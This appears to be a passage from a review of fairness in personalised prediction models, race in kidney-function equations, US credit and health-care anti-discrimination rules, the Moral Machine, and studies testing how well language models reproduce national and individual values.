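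For Black women, the personalised model was wrong 55.5% of the time, worse than random guessing. A model trained only on Black women's data improved on this by 33.1 points according to one part of the paper and 37.3 according to another. The paper also gives two figures for the largest loss among the other groups, 2.7 and 5.2 points. The test sample was a fifth of the patients, or about 413 people divided into six groups, so the error rates for the smaller groups are imprecise.

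Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a clinical model should include race only if there is evidence that it improves predictions. Even then, race may stand in for social conditions such as poverty or poor access to care, and treating it as a fixed property of the patient could distract from those causes. They still want hospitals to record race, because nobody can measure a model's accuracy for Black patients without knowing which patients are Black.

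### Race in kidney-function estimates

The best-known dispute over a race variable concerns a much simpler formula, used to estimate kidney function. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove.

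From 1999, a widely used American equation also included race, multiplying the estimate for Black patients by about 1.2. Its 2009 successor used 1.159. In the studies behind these equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The developers suggested this was because Black people have more muscle on average, but the evidence was weak. The equations also required a yes-or-no answer about race, which makes little sense for someone with one Black parent.

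The multiplier could affect access to a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimated GFR falls to 20 or below. Suppose two patients, one of them Black, have the same age, sex and creatinine level. If the 2009 equation gives 18 for the patient who isn't Black, it gives 20.9 for the Black patient, who can't start building up waiting time until the disease gets worse. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health-care providers from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, links the adjusted equation to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists.

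In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues compared it with the old one in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021). They also tested the old equation with the multiplier simply deleted. The table shows the median difference between estimated and measured GFR, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

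| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier would have left Black patients with larger errors than before. Refitting the equation instead spread the error between the groups. Judged by accuracy alone, this brought Black patients little benefit, because their typical error changed direction but stayed about the same size, and it made the estimates worse for everyone else.

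Overestimating kidney function can delay a referral or a transplant, which was the main harm that critics of the old equation wanted to end. Underestimating it brings specialist care sooner, but can also lead doctors to reduce a drug's dose, withhold a medicine such as metformin for diabetes, or turn someone down as a kidney donor. Those who worried about removing race from the equation pointed to these harms for Black patients and to later diagnosis for others.

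Fair-use tests based on accuracy can't settle this argument because they assume that every group wants the most accurate prediction. Joren and colleagues note that this assumption can be wrong when a model predicts organ failure for transplants. A patient who needs a kidney benefits from a low estimate of kidney function, whether or not it is accurate.

In 2022, the American transplant network stopped hospitals from using race-based estimates. From January 2023, it required them to credit Black candidates already on the list with the waiting time they had lost. By March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,000 candidates had been credited with an average of two years.

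Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine avoids much of the trade-off. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood, and it depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that race-free equations using both substances were more accurate than the new creatinine equation, with smaller differences between Black participants and others. The second blood test gives information about the patient's own kidneys that race had only roughly approximated.

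Leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't guarantee that the model will be equally accurate across racial groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, don't use a patient's race. The Office for Civil Rights notes that they can still overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which delays their care.

### Testing, switching models and opting out

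For the basic test of fair use, developers need to train only one additional model, without the group attributes. They then compare the two models' errors for each group on people who were not in either model's training data. With six groups, checking rationality takes six comparisons and checking envy-freeness takes another thirty, one for each identity that each group could falsely report.

If a group does worse under the personalised model, developers can give that group the generic model's predictions instead. In the kidney-injury study, this removed the harm to Black men and men of "other" race without changing anyone else's predictions. Developers can also train a model on the group's own data and use it if it performs better, as it did for Black women. They should choose the model on one set of patients and measure the benefit on another, because otherwise a model that performs well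 on a few patients by chance will look better than it is.

The developer makes the choice in both of these remedies, but Joren and colleagues let the person choose, in what they call participatory personalisation. People decide whether to report their group when they receive a prediction, after seeing how much reporting should improve its accuracy. Someone who reports nothing should do at least as well as under the generic model. The system requests additional details only if they would improve predictions.

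In the invented example, young women would decline to report their age and sex, and the generic model would give them the correct answer. Old men get the right answer either way, so they needn't report anything. Total errors fall from 24 to zero. In a more realistic test, using data on intensive care deaths, the system estimated that patients over 30 who had reported being HIV-positive could cut their error rate by another 21.5 points by adding their age. It offered no option to report being under 30, because that would not have helped.

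The full version of the system had the lowest overall error on all six clinical datasets. In one set of heart patients it made errors 10.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the standard personalised model, while asking for 83.3% as much personal data. Most of this improvement came from having many models available and assigning each group the one that suited it, rather than from consent. When people could choose only between the standard personalised model and the generic one, the overall error rate never changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. In another set of heart patients, the full system still did significantly worse than the generic model for one group.

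Participants in these tests did not choose whether to report their details. Joren and colleagues assumed that people would do so whenever it improved their predictions. Real patients may misunderstand the estimated gain, or may not want to disclose their HIV status however large the gain. If many people opt out, developers also can't safely retrain the system on data from the rest, who may differ from those who opted out.

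Opting out also fails to protect people if the system guesses what they withheld. Joren and colleagues tested models that filled in missing group attributes from a person's other data. In one dataset, a wrong guess could raise a group's error rate by 4.6 points. Even a correct guess would hurt the young women in the invented example. Chatbots that guess a user's identity have the same problem.

### Why harm to small groups is hard to detect

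All of these remedies depend on knowing which groups end up worse off, and the data may not show this for small groups. Two sexes, three age bands and three racial categories make 18 groups, and adding HIV status makes 36. Each added attribute divides the same patients into smaller groups, and the smallest are often the ones there is most reason to worry about.

The sleep-apnoea study included 49 men under 30. A test sample containing a fifth of them has about ten, so one more mistake raises their error rate by about ten percentage points, which is about as large as the worst loss for any group in the whole test.

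Testing two models on the same people makes them easier to compare, but only the people for whom exactly one model is right show which is better. Suppose a group has four such people and the generic model is right about all of them. If the models were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in sixteen. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a bound on how many people a group needs before a gain on the training data reliably carries over to new people. That number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gain, so confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many people.

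A test that finds no significant harm to a small group is therefore weak evidence of safety, so the developer's default matters a great deal. If developers keep an attribute until someone proves that it harms a group, small groups bear the risk, but if they use it only for groups that demonstrably gain, small groups may miss out on some real improvements. Suriyakumar and colleagues favour requiring evidence of gain before using race, and they suggest not asking for sensitive or costly information that brings no detectable benefit. That seems right for information such as HIV status, which can be harmful to disclose, but less obviously right for age, which most patients give readily and which often has a direct medical effect.

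### US rules on credit scores

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a lender generally may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. This rule applies even when the attribute makes predictions more accurate. A score that used sex and improved predictions for both men and women would still break it, and so would a separate model for each sex.

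Age is the main exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use it, as long as applicants aged 62 or over don't lose points for their age. Lenders may use separate scorecards for different age groups, subject to the same limit. The regulation also bars lenders from using statistics about how likely women are to have children to predict that a particular applicant's income will fall, and it requires them to judge income from part-time work by the applicant's own circumstances.

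These rules cover what a lender feeds into a score. Until this year, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group without adequate justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the test on the grounds that the Act doesn't authorise it. A lender still can't use a neutral criterion as a proxy for race or sex in order to advantage or disadvantage people. But if a model picks up such a proxy from its training data without anyone intending it, this federal rule no longer provides a remedy for the unequal result.

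Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and for other credit under some state laws. The CFPB's rule change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance.

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and is being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), one of four plaintiffs, accuses the CFPB of reversing 50 years of fair-lending protections. Written arguments continue until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so lenders have to follow the new version for now.

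### US rules on tools for patient care

Health-care law is more permissive about inputs. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation (eCFR, § 92.210) specifically covers "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

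The provision therefore allows a clinical formula to include race or sex, but the organisation using it has to look for harm. In its 2025 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights treats race as more suspect than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. In the letter's kidney equation example, a hospital could switch to the race-free version, or keep the old one and make sure that Black patients don't lose referrals or transplant places because of it.

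The definition of a tool is broad enough to include a language model that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that a patient consults at home. It is less clear how the duty to look for race as an input applies to a model that infers race from a name or writing style, although the general ban on discrimination applies either way.

Two recent changes affect the wider regulation. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest, which includes § 92.210, remains in force. Later in 2026 HHS issued another rule, examined in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), that ends the use of disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil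 Rights Act, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes.

The Section 1557 regulation incorporates the department's Title VI rules, so this change could make it harder to challenge a tool that harms one racial group without using race as an input. A separate provision requires checks on tools that do use race, and it is uncertain how much the new rule will affect its enforcement.

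## Steering a model towards a country's values

No later outcome can show whether a car with failed brakes was right to hit one group of people to save another, whereas a hospital can check a risk score against what happens to its patients. Researchers who want machines to act on human values in cases like the car's have therefore asked people what they prefer, and the answers vary by country.

### The Moral Machine

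In June 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group of people or pets, or swerve and kill another. The dilemmas varied the number of victims, their species, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. They also varied whether pedestrians were crossing legally and which group would die if the car stayed on course.

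*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than older ones. They had weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over less fit people, and executives over homeless people.

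The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by the pattern of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one contained Latin America, France and some territories with a history of French rule. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also favoured women more and cared less about saving humans over pets.

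These differences are mostly in strength. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern in 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Personal characteristics mattered even less. Nearly half a million Moral Machine visitors gave details such as age, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any preference. However, the visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries.

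### From millions of preferences to one decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed letting such preferences decide for a car once it had run out of safe and lawful options. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the website. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to choose between pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 numbers describes each outcome, including how many people it involves and how many of them are, for example, girls or male athletes.
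2. Work out how much weight each voter gives to each number. As in a medical risk score, an outcome's score is a weighted sum, written β·x. The model assumes that the voter picks outcome x over outcome z with probability Φ(β·x − β·z). The function Φ gives 50% when the scores are equal and about 84% when x is one point ahead. A computer finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.
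3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. When a dilemma arises, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest.

Developers do the averaging in advance because a car has only a split second to react. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the averaged model's highest-scoring outcome would be a winner under most common voting rules, so designers don't have to choose between them.

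Averaging the weights can still give a different result from a vote. Suppose a car can save either two adults or one child, and three people vote on which to save. Two of them give 2 points for each person saved and 1 extra point for a child, so they prefer the adults by 4 points to 3. The third gives 1 point for each person and 4 extra for a child, and so prefers the child by 5 points to 2. A majority would save the adults. The average weights are 1⅔ points for each person and 2 extra for a child, which gives the adults 3⅓ points and the child 3⅔. With these weights, the car saves the child because one voter's strong preference outweighs two mild ones.

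Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This comparison tests the averaging shortcut, but not whether the individual models matched real people. Each voter had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, the method picked the right winner only 84.3% of the time, even with 30 choices per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect much of the error to cancel out across voters.

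Pooling everyone also hides the differences between countries and gives the most influence to the countries with the most visitors. Designers could instead average the weights within each country. A car would then give more weight to youth in much of Latin America than in Japan.

The method looks more defensible where the voters know the problem and have a stake in it. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, worked with researchers to apply it to decisions about which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

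### The German rule and the need to choose

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) was a panel appointed by the transport minister. Its ninth rule prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which conflicts directly with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data.

The commission was less definite about whether cars should take into account the number of people harmed. It thought that programming cars to reduce the total number of injuries could be justifiable if this lowered the risk equally for every road user, before anyone knew who would be in an accident. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is expected to benefit everyone although it harms a few people. But it rejected sacrificing one person to save several others, and its members could not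 agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger.

One reason not to simply follow the majority is that the Moral Machine measured prejudices in the same way as principles. It found a preference for saving more lives, but also one for saving executives over homeless people. This preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality, so a self-driving car that followed national preferences would favour the rich over the poor most strongly in the most unequal countries.

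There is also a philosophical objection to steering a model towards a country's values. *The Relativistic Car* explains that a moral relativist can hold that an action is right in one culture and wrong in another because the dominant beliefs differ, while a universalist holds that it is right in both or wrong in both, whatever most people believe. For a universalist, even if a survey shows that most people in a country favour sparing the young, that doesn't make it right to do so there.

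The usual reply is that designers have to choose some rule. Awad and colleagues argue that people need to agree beforehand on how cars should handle these dilemmas, however rare they are. Even a car that always brakes in a straight line, or chooses at random, follows a rule that affects who dies. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid the question, but it isn't a reason to prefer the majority's rule to the German one. Ignoring age is also a rule, and an easier one to follow, since the car doesn't have to estimate anyone's age.

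Awad and colleagues warn that people may refuse to buy or tolerate driverless cars if they find the rules unacceptable, and they expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. Their data are useful for predicting that reaction, though they don't claim that policymakers must follow public opinion. Even for prediction, the data are limited, because a visitor to the website who thought that the car should ignore age could not say so and had to choose one of the two groups.

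### How cultural prompting works

With chatbots, researchers usually start from existing surveys of national values. They tell a model to answer as a person from a given country would, a method called *cultural prompting*, and compare its answers with those of real people there.

One common source is the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a similar European survey and uses ten questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust in other people, national pride and signing petitions. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds weighted combinations of the answers that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. The two main combinations become the axes of a map, one running from "survival" to "self-expression"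 values and the other from traditional to secular values. Each country's position is the average position of its respondents.

To place a model on the map, the researchers put "You are a citizen of" and the country's name before each question, then ask, for example, how happy the model would say it is on a scale from 1 to 4. They convert its ten answers into a point with the same weights they used for people. The cultural distance is the length of a straight line between the model's point and the country's:

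d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

Other studies use a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions and produces six scores, for power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, "masculinity", avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. Four questions determine each score. For power distance, the formula is

35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C,

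where m7 is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant that centres the scores on 50. If the average answer to question 7 rises by one point on its five-point scale, the power distance score rises by 35. Small changes in how a model answers can therefore make it look like a different country.

### What cultural prompting achieves

Tao, Viberg and colleagues introduced the map-based test for language models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). When they named no country, OpenAI's models gave answers close to those of Western populations. In many cases, naming a country brought the answers closer to that country's, but in others it failed to do so or made the mismatch worse.

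*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used Hofstede's questionnaire to test eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model answered it 50 times with no country specified and 50 times for each of six countries. The researchers measured a model's distance from a country by adding up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's.

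Without a country in the prompt, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. The DeepSeek models were further from China than from any of the other five countries. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance for seven models. For DeepSeek V3.1, it fell by 24%. The exception was Llama 3.1, which moved further from five of the six countries. The table shows the change for each country, summed across all eight models.

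| Country in the prompt | Change in distance from that country |
|---|---|
| India | −22.3% |
| Japan | −19.1% |
| China | −17.2% |
| United States | −13.2% |
| Iran | +3.5% |
| France | +13.6% |

Even for India, the models' scores still differed from the real ones by an average of about 21 points per dimension, down from about 27. When answering as French people, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. Taken together, they were almost as close to the United States as when they answered as Americans.

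Eren and colleagues tested whether a better instruction would help. They used DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically. One language model proposes instructions, the model under test answers the survey questions with each one, and the program keeps the instruction that gives the smallest average distance. The researchers optimised the instruction on 80% of the countries and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every country had been in the test group. The table shows average distances on the two-axis map for the most successful version, in which a large model proposed the instructions.

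| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of…" | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The simple sentence helped every model, and optimisation improved on it for four of the five. When a very small model proposed the instructions, optimisation clearly beat the simple sentence only for Llama 4. The gains also varied by country. With an optimised instruction, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan's values but only 0.14 closer to those of the United States, which it already resembled.

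### Whether the scores measure values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the survey answers of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depend on details that shouldn't affect an opinion. They asked 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the options or changing whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

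Khan and colleagues found similar instability in a simulated hiring task. They used 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten so that each pair expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. On three of Hofstede's six dimensions, the models' preferences changed significantly depending on whether the prompt described the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Asking the models for reasons before the rating also changed the results on three dimensions.

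The answer options given to a model can create an apparent preference. Earlier research had concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues obtained a similar ranking of 11 countries when the model had to favour one country in each pair. When they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. This shows how much a forced choice, which the Moral Machine also imposed on its visitors, can affect the result. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally in every situation.

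They also compared the distance between the models' answers and people's answers with the distance between the answers of different countries. This is a more demanding test of cultural prompting than whether it brings a model closer to a country than before. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With prompts optimised by DSPy, they were still 1.94 times as far away. Survey answers from another country would have been a better guide to what people in Japan think than the answers of a model asked to respond as a Japanese person.

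This is compatible with the gains Eren and colleagues found, because a model can improve a lot and still be a poor substitute for a neighbouring country's survey. The tests also differ. Eren and colleagues reduced ten answers to two coordinates, whereas Khan and colleagues compared 180 answers one by one. Some of the gap in Khan and colleagues' test may be an artefact, because a country's average answer can fall between two options but a model has to pick one.

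A small distance between a model's scores and a country's can also be misleading if the model gives similar answers for every country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' scores for different countries clustered tightly near the middle of almost every Hofstede dimension. Suppose two countries score 45 and 90 on individualism, and a model gives 50 for both. The model is only 5 points away from the first country, which looks like good adaptation, but it has not adapted to either.

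The same flattening appears outside questionnaires. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote when told to be from those countries. On measures of style such as ambiguity and open-endedness, the standard deviation was 0.0785 for people and 0.029 for models. Of four predictions about people based on Hofstede's dimensions, only the one about indulgence was clearly correct. Anonymous questions on one website are limited evidence about a culture, but the result is a reason not to treat a country's Hofstede profile as a description of how its people behave.

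A country's name may instead change a model's answers in much the same way as any other extra words would. Researchers can check for this as they would use a placebo in medicine, by adding a detail unrelated to culture, such as a house number, and seeing whether the answers still change. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving four models culturally relevant and irrelevant details, on some tests where culture should matter, such as etiquette, and on others where it shouldn't, such as academic knowledge. Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed their answers significantly with both kinds of detail and on both kinds of test, but GPT-4 did not.

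A placebo effect can explain why answers change, but random changes would not reliably bring a model closer to the country in the prompt, as happened with all five models in the 2026 study. The models may have moved closer because they start near the self-expression end of the map when no country is named, so almost any move towards the middle brings them closer to most countries. A stricter test would check whether a model ends up closer to Jordan when the prompt names Jordan than when it names Peru. Luther and Brown's French results suggest that some models would do badly on this test.

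### Survey agreement and practical tasks

A model that reproduced a country's survey answers perfectly might still be no better at anything its users need. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in different ways and measuring its performance on ten tasks, two for each of five languages. The tasks included detecting hate speech in Arabic, threats in Bengali and spam in Chinese.

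One version of the model learned from World Values Survey answers. Another used the researchers' own method, CultureManager, which searches the web for task-relevant material about each culture and turns it into about 1,000 training examples. These might show, for instance, how gender bias appears in discussions of Chinese family life. The method trains a separate add-on for each culture, so that one culture's norms don't interfere with another's, and the model selects an add-on based on the input text. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how well a model finds the relevant messages without flagging others by mistake.

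| Language | Original model | Cultural prompt | Survey training | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 61.7 |

Survey training helped a lot in Arabic and Turkish, hardly at all in Bengali and Spanish, and made the model worse in Chinese. Task-specific training was better in all five languages, which makes sense because survey data, such as how important family is to the average Chinese respondent, doesn't help much with tasks like recognising spam. With the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, survey training slightly lowered the Arabic score, from 65.1 to 63.3, and raised the Bengali score from 33.0 to 37.2. CultureManager reached 67.6 in Arabic and 50.7 in Bengali.

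Survey training did better on a test of cultural knowledge covering topics such as food and etiquette. It improved another small model's scores for four of five countries, though task-specific training again did better for all five. A cultural prompt, which asks the model to think like a member of a culture, lowered the scores for four countries, so such prompts evidently don't give a model knowledge that it lacks.

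These tasks have answers that the people who labelled the data considered right, and none involves giving advice. They therefore don't show whether a person in Mexico gets better financial advice from a model whose survey answers match the Mexican average. There is reason to doubt this, because questions about happiness, national pride and petitions don't cover which savings accounts are available in Mexico or whether a particular saver needs the money in three years.

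In *Don't Box Me In*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to treating culture as a fixed label, since people may draw on several cultures and adjust to the person they are talking to. Their system, DyCAC, represents a user as a weighted mixture of national Hofstede profiles. After each message, it updates the weights, then blends the mixture with an estimate of the user's style taken from the conversation. On a test of emotional understanding in seven languages, DyCAC raised Gemma 3 12B's average score from 31.4 to 41.9. The best competing method scored 41.4.

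DyCAC also tracks what the user seems to believe and want, so the cultural part may not account for all of the improvement. It still interprets individual behaviour through national averages. In the researchers' example, a user who stresses personal autonomy and direct decision-making shifts the mixture towards profiles such as that of the United States. The system could respond to the user's wish for autonomy without associating it with any country.

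## Demographic profiles compared with a person's own values

A model can match a country's average answers and still be wrong about most of its people. To test how well a model fits individuals, researchers need each person's answers and the demographic details a system might have about them. The World Values Survey contains both. Zhong and colleagues used it to test whether giving a model a person's demographic profile makes its answers more like that person's, or only more like those of the person's group.

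They drew 1,000 respondents and 55 questions from the survey, five questions from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered every question by choosing one option, under three conditions:

- *No profile.* The model received only the question, so it had no basis for answering differently for different people.
- *Demographic profile.* The prompt listed the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socio-economic status and immigration status.
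- *Dialogue.* A conversation about careers or investment replaced the profile. In one of them, the user begins by saying that he is 57, does clerical work in Serbia and wants to raise his income.

In the simulated dialogues, GPT-5 played the user, working from the respondent's demographic profile, and a smaller model played the chatbot. This produced 1,000 conversations on each topic.

### Measuring accuracy and homogenisation

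Write H_u for the list of answers that person u gave in the survey, and S_u for the model's answers on that person's behalf. Zhong and colleagues define *value alignment accuracy* as the average correlation between the two lists across all N people:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ ρ(S_u, H_u)

The correlation ρ is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

The *homogenisation rate* also requires a group centroid, C_g, which is the list of median answers that members of group g gave to each question. The rate is the share of people for whom

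‖S_u − C_g‖ < ‖H_u − C_g‖

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. In words, a person counts as homogenised if the model's answers are closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers are. Zhong and colleagues calculated the rate for each of the six attributes in the profile and averaged the results.

In an example with three questions on ten-point scales, the group centroid is (5, 5, 5), the person answers (2, 9, 5) and the model answers (4, 6, 5). The person's distance from the centroid is √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5. The model's distance is √(1² + 1² + 0²), or about 1.4, so this person counts as homogenised.

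The model's answers still lean the same way as the person's on both questions where the person differs from the group, and they are closer to the person's answers (3.6 away) than the centroid is (5 away). Their correlation with the person's answers is above 0.99, because correlation ignores how extreme the answers are. A toned-down version of someone's views can therefore get an almost perfect accuracy score and still count as homogenised. A low homogenisation rate doesn't show that a model represents the person accurately either, because the rate only measures closeness to the group. A model that answered (8, 1, 5), the reverse of this person's views, would not count as homogenising them, since it would be just as far from the centroid as they are.

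For comparison, Zhong and colleagues checked how often a randomly chosen member of the same group was closer to the centroid than the person in question. This happened about 50% of the time, as expected when comparing two people from the same group.

A model that gave everyone moderate answers could still produce a rate above 50%. To test whether the groups mattered, Zhong and colleagues used a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the respondents, so that a 25-year-old might be labelled a pensioner, then recalculated the rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the real rate is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the model's answers are closer to the centroids of people's actual groups than chance would explain. This is good evidence that the groups play some part in the homogenisation, but it doesn't show how much of it they account for.

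### What the profiles changed

The table shows accuracy under each condition, and the homogenisation rate with a profile and with a dialogue. The dialogue columns are averages of the career and investment conversations.

| Model | Accuracy, no profile | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Rate, profile | Rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
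| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models. The largest gains were for Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ, which had the lowest scores without a profile. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose only from 0.584 to 0.613, and its answers homogenised 80.8% of users. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate with a profile, and its answers still homogenised 69.4% of users.

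In the five models that improved, the permutation test was significant for all six attributes. For Qwen2.5 7B it was significant for only three, so some of that model's homogenisation may come from giving moderate answers in general. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the higher rate.

GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 with no information about anyone because the correlation is calculated across questions, separately for each person. Nearly everyone says that family is important, and far fewer people say the same about politics, so a model that predicts the same sensible answers for everybody gets a fairly high score. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn about this measure and recommend correlating across people, one question at a time, which shows whether a model's predictions distinguish people who are more in favour of something from those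 who are less. By that standard, Zhong and colleagues' accuracy scores show little about whether a profile helps a model distinguish between people.

### Conversations in place of profiles

Replacing the profile with a dialogue lowered the homogenisation rate in all seven models, and in five it fell below the 50% baseline. Longer conversations lowered the rate in some models. In the career dialogues, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one exchange and 80.5% after three, then dropped to 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell gradually, while Qwen2.5 72B's was still 72.9% after five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of labels prompts a model to retrieve the group's typical answers, and that details about the individual build up over a conversation and override those answers.

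But with a dialogue, four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, were less accurate than with no user information. GPT-5 had invented the users' remarks from demographic profiles, so any individual details in them did not come from the real survey respondents. The models' answers moved away from the group's, but the models had no evidence of how each respondent differed from it.

Random error also lowers the rate, which probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate. The model chose a middling answer when given the Serbian clerk's profile and asked how much confidence he would have in elections. After the investment dialogue, it chose "a great deal" but explained that it would answer "none at all".

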